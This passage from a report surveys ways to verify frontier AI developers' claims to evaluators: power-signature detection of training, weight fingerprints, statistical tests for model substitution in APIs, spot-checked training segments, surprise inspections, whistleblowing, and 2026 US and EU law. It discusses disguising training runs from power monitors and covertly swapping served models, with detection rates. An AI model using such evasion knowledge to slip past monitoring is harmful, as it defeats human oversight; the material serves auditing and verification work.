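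Researchers have since tested some of the sensors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected training at least 96 percent of the time, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise tested, it still detected at least 87 percent of runs from a day of readings.

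In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to produce an equally good model. Only a developer that is hiding something needs this extra computing, whereas every inspected developer has to host inspectors.

But the meter detects the rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current drawn by a real chip. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The monitor also needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work for comparison.

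So far, only rough monitoring is ready for use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings can already reveal large clusters of chips, but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. Checking the register against invoices and the company's own logs needs no new technology, but an honest developer would have to record every experiment, and careless records could look like concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a gap may only mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities, so evaluators should ask for an explanation before reporting a violation.

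### Fingerprints of the weights

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model and later wants to know whether the company is still using it. A program can turn the file of weights into a short code called a cryptographic fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a code usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The code reveals almost nothing about the weights, so the company can share it safely.

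The evaluator tests model A on 3 March and records its fingerprint, which begins 7c41. On 20 March the evaluator takes the fingerprint of the model on a server that handles customer requests. If all 64 characters match, the server holds exactly the file that the evaluator tested. The evaluator can check a second listed model, B, the same way. But neither match would reveal a model C that the company never listed, because a match proves only that two files are identical.

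A large developer runs its models on many servers, so the evaluator should choose which ones to check. If 1 percent of the servers run something else, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Companies often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint even if the answers stay almost the same. An honest developer can avoid a false alarm by registering the converted file and letting evaluators repeat a few tests on it.

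The weights are also only part of the product. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops cryptographic checks on a model's answers, notes that fingerprints reveal changes only in the files they cover. A register would have to record the software that splits text into pieces, the rules for choosing each word, and the version of the program that runs the model. Safety filters need their own entries because a developer can change them without changing the weights.

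Evaluators must also be able to trust whatever computes the fingerprint. A fingerprint that the developer supplies from its own records is weak evidence of what its servers are running. According to Harack and colleagues, security features in existing chips already allow simple versions of this check, while more specialised hardware is still theoretical. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) proposes that a trusted registrar record a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, which is a code that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. Users could then check mathematically that an answer came from the registered model.

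### Comparing the tested model with the one on sale

Evaluators who can't access the servers can save a sample of answers from the test, later put the same questions to the public service, and check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source.

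Much of this research is designed to catch services that sell access to one model and supply another, but evaluators could also use it to check a developer's own service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), 250 requests per audit were enough to clearly distinguish honest service from complete substitution across 240 pairings of 16 models. Because the audit needs so few requests, an evaluator could repeat it every week.

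A service that uses a different model only occasionally is harder to detect. If it does so for 2 percent of requests, a sample of 250 will contain about five answers from the other model. *API-TAIL* (2026) handles this case by using the auditor's own copy of the declared model to judge how likely that model was to give each answer. The paper also warns that honest services run the same model with different settings, so an auditor who compares them all with one reference setup can mistake a legitimate choice of settings for fraud.

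Chance causes some false alarms too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold access to well-known models, used a test that wrongly flags an honest service 5 percent of the time. An evaluator who applied it once to each of 20 honest services would accuse one on average. Passing doesn't prove that a service is honest either, because the test covers only the questions asked.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a more exact check. The verifier recomputes the answers with the declared weights and settings, including the starting number for the random choices, so that only tiny numerical differences should remain. This requires much more from the developer than comparing ordinary answers, which requires almost nothing from it and which evaluators can do without telling it when.

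### Spot checks on training

A developer might claim it trained a model without any data on dangerous viruses. Neither a fingerprint nor a comparison of answers can confirm this. Evaluators could repeat the training run, but this would be very expensive, and two honest runs never produce exactly the same weights.

Short stretches of training are easier to repeat. In Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, the trainer divides a run into segments and regularly records fingerprints of its checkpoints in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The verifier then picks segments at random, repeats them from the saved starting points, and compares the results. If a share s of the segments is invented and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

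1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10 percent of the segments are invented, checking 20 gives the verifier an 88 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking 44 gives a 99 percent chance. If only 1 percent are invented, the verifier needs 299 checks for a 95 percent chance. These figures hold only if the trainer must commit to the whole run before it can learn which segments the verifier will check.

The system also compares statistics from the run with those from the verifier's own training. It rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs, so an honest developer would want the right to a second check. The tests used networks with at most 500,000 weights, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a model for comparison.

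*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that is closer to practical use and was tested on language models with up to 2 billion weights. The method adds a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed record at every update, and repeats a random selection of updates. On the largest run, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. At that rate, a 90-day run would take up to 17 days longer, a serious delay for a company racing its competitors. The record also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help evaluators find out whether a model had trained on their private questions. The fast version works only if the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record.

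Even a 2-billion-weight model is far smaller than today's leading models. A full mathematical proof that training happened as declared would require less trust, but *OVIG* (2026) reports that such proofs still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models. With any method, evaluators can check only the training runs they know about.

### Unannounced dates and repeat visits

Preparing a cleaner version for the test is risky when evaluators choose the dates. With a fixed quota of visits, the developer would know when none were left, so evaluators could instead make an independent random draw each week, with a 1 in 13 chance of a visit. This averages four visits a year, and a ten-week violation has about a 55 percent chance of overlapping with at least one. An honest developer has to keep staff and secure computers available at all times, which is a bigger burden than hosting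 four scheduled visits.

Access after release matters because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, a developer can make even an unchanged model riskier by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. To match the pace of change, the proposal would have auditors review company rules once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the public service continuously. A certificate would state the conditions it depends on and lapse if those conditions changed.

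Nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel a certificate, and frequent checks produce false alarms. If a weekly check wrongly flags an honest developer 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 41 percent. Evaluators can reduce this to about 0.5 percent by reporting a problem only if an independent second check confirms it. But if each check detects a real problem 80 percent of the time, requiring two lowers the weekly detection rate to 64 percent. Requiring the second check is usually worthwhile for a problem that will last until the next week's check, but less so for one that could do serious harm within days.

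### Reports from staff

An employee who has worked on an unlisted model can reveal it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest of their methods to start, but say that how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose 30 employees know about a hidden model and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 79 percent, or 23 percent if only five know. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues share fears and incentives. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the project among five people, but it then loses the help of everyone else. The prospect of a report therefore makes large projects harder to hide.

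Harack and colleagues are sceptical of whistleblowing programmes for secret government work, since a state can choose loyal staff, hide the activity from anyone who might speak, and threaten potential whistleblowers or their families. They expect better results in more open settings. A company has fewer ways to frighten its staff, although the threat of dismissal, lawsuits or the loss of shares can be enough to keep them quiet. Protecting staff from retaliation therefore raises the probability of detection more than providing a hotline they are afraid to use.

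Honest developers risk mistaken or malicious reports, and employees may reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that reports be narrow and go to a confidential body. That body can check a claim against the register and the computing records before anyone publishes an accusation.

### Publishing refused requests

Evaluators will sometimes ask for things a developer won't give them. If their report omits these refusals, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing or weren't allowed to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that reports list what the auditors excluded and why, including denials of access. If a company refused without adequate justification, the auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

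Publishing refusals removes much of the uncertainty that protects silent managers in Dye's model, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already allows it.

An honest developer may refuse to hand over a document because it would help thieves or expose a customer, so the evaluators should publish the developer's reason and any alternative it offered. They should describe the request in general terms, since the wording could reveal a secret. A developer that offers another way to answer the question deserves much less suspicion than one that offers nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for quick arbitration when the two sides disagree about a refusal. Without it, evaluators could embarrass a company by making unreasonable requests and publishing the refusals.

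### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines many of these features into four levels, which indicate how much an audit could have found. The table summarises the levels, including the proposal's very rough cost estimates and its January 2026 forecasts of when each would be feasible.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
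| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, mostly prompts and replies | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible already |
| 2 | Months, with some access to internals, logs and staff | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
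| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and records | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous, with short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

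The proposal recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors learn little about a company's honesty until level 3, where they use computing records to look for undisclosed models.

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. By late 2026, the tools for checking training runs and power use were still research prototypes, so reaching level 4 in 2027 looks optimistic. METR has continuing access at Anthropic, one feature of level 3, but the published terms don't give it authority over every model and record.

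Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about what states could do. They reviewed research in several fields and deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that military computers would also need checking. They conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre where both sides could run checks on secret data. The plan uses existing kinds of technology, but nobody has yet tested it at full scale.

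### What the law required in late 2026

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for signatories to use independent external evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. Its description of a healthy safety culture includes protecting employees who report serious risks to the authorities.

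The AI Act itself is stricter. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, with independent experts if necessary, and to fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to impose these fines from August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to state how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a serious danger,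 and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, it will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties falling on large developers. Cooley finds that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law. The main additions Cooley lists concern incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight, and don't include a duty to admit outside evaluators. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office might use this power to demand more detail than the Act does.

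The American penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. Both states now define a large developer partly by annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue.

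Suppose a false safety statement lets a company avoid a delay that would cost it $20 million. The lie is profitable even if the company is certain to pay a $1 million fine. If the company has $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, and a 10 percent chance of paying it outweighs the gain. A company caught lying in California would probably also face lawsuits and lose customers, so the fine understates the total penalty. But these losses depend on somebody discovering the lie, and neither state law gives outside evaluators much power to discover it.

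The state laws may also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Would demanding terms do more harm than good?

Strict terms could drive honest developers away by raising the cost of hosting evaluators or the risk of a false alarm. Governments can make passing more valuable by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, and evaluators can reduce false alarms by rechecking their results before they publish. Lawmakers can also make inspection compulsory, but acceptance would then reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, so the public would depend entirely on how much the evaluators could find.

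Audits also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $500,000 audit is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10 percent for one that earns $5 million. The obvious remedy is to reserve the most demanding terms for the most capable models, with public or industry funds paying for smaller developers' audits. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had sold anything. A threshold based on computing power would be more likely to include such a company.

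The security objection is harder to answer. Any outside access risks leaks, and a thief could also learn from a full register which unreleased models exist. Harack (2026) replies in *AI Verification* that software can do much of the examining. Both sides can read a program beforehand and confirm that it will report only the agreed result, whereas a human inspector will remember whatever else they saw.

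OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. An agreed program ran on data from more than one party while each kept its own data private, using confidential computing, a form of secure enclave built into some AI chips. Harack thinks evaluators could use the approach at scale today. *Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious because the tests had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Harack concedes that current versions might not withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China.

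Inspection could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to very large computing projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware, so that no single government could shut down a rival's data centre.

Evaluators can start before security is perfect. Fingerprints and comparisons of public answers reveal few secrets, so developers could allow them now, and could keep the detailed register on their own premises for evaluators to read. But even an honest developer has good reason to keep the weights of its most capable models on its own machines until the secure hardware has survived serious attempts to break it.
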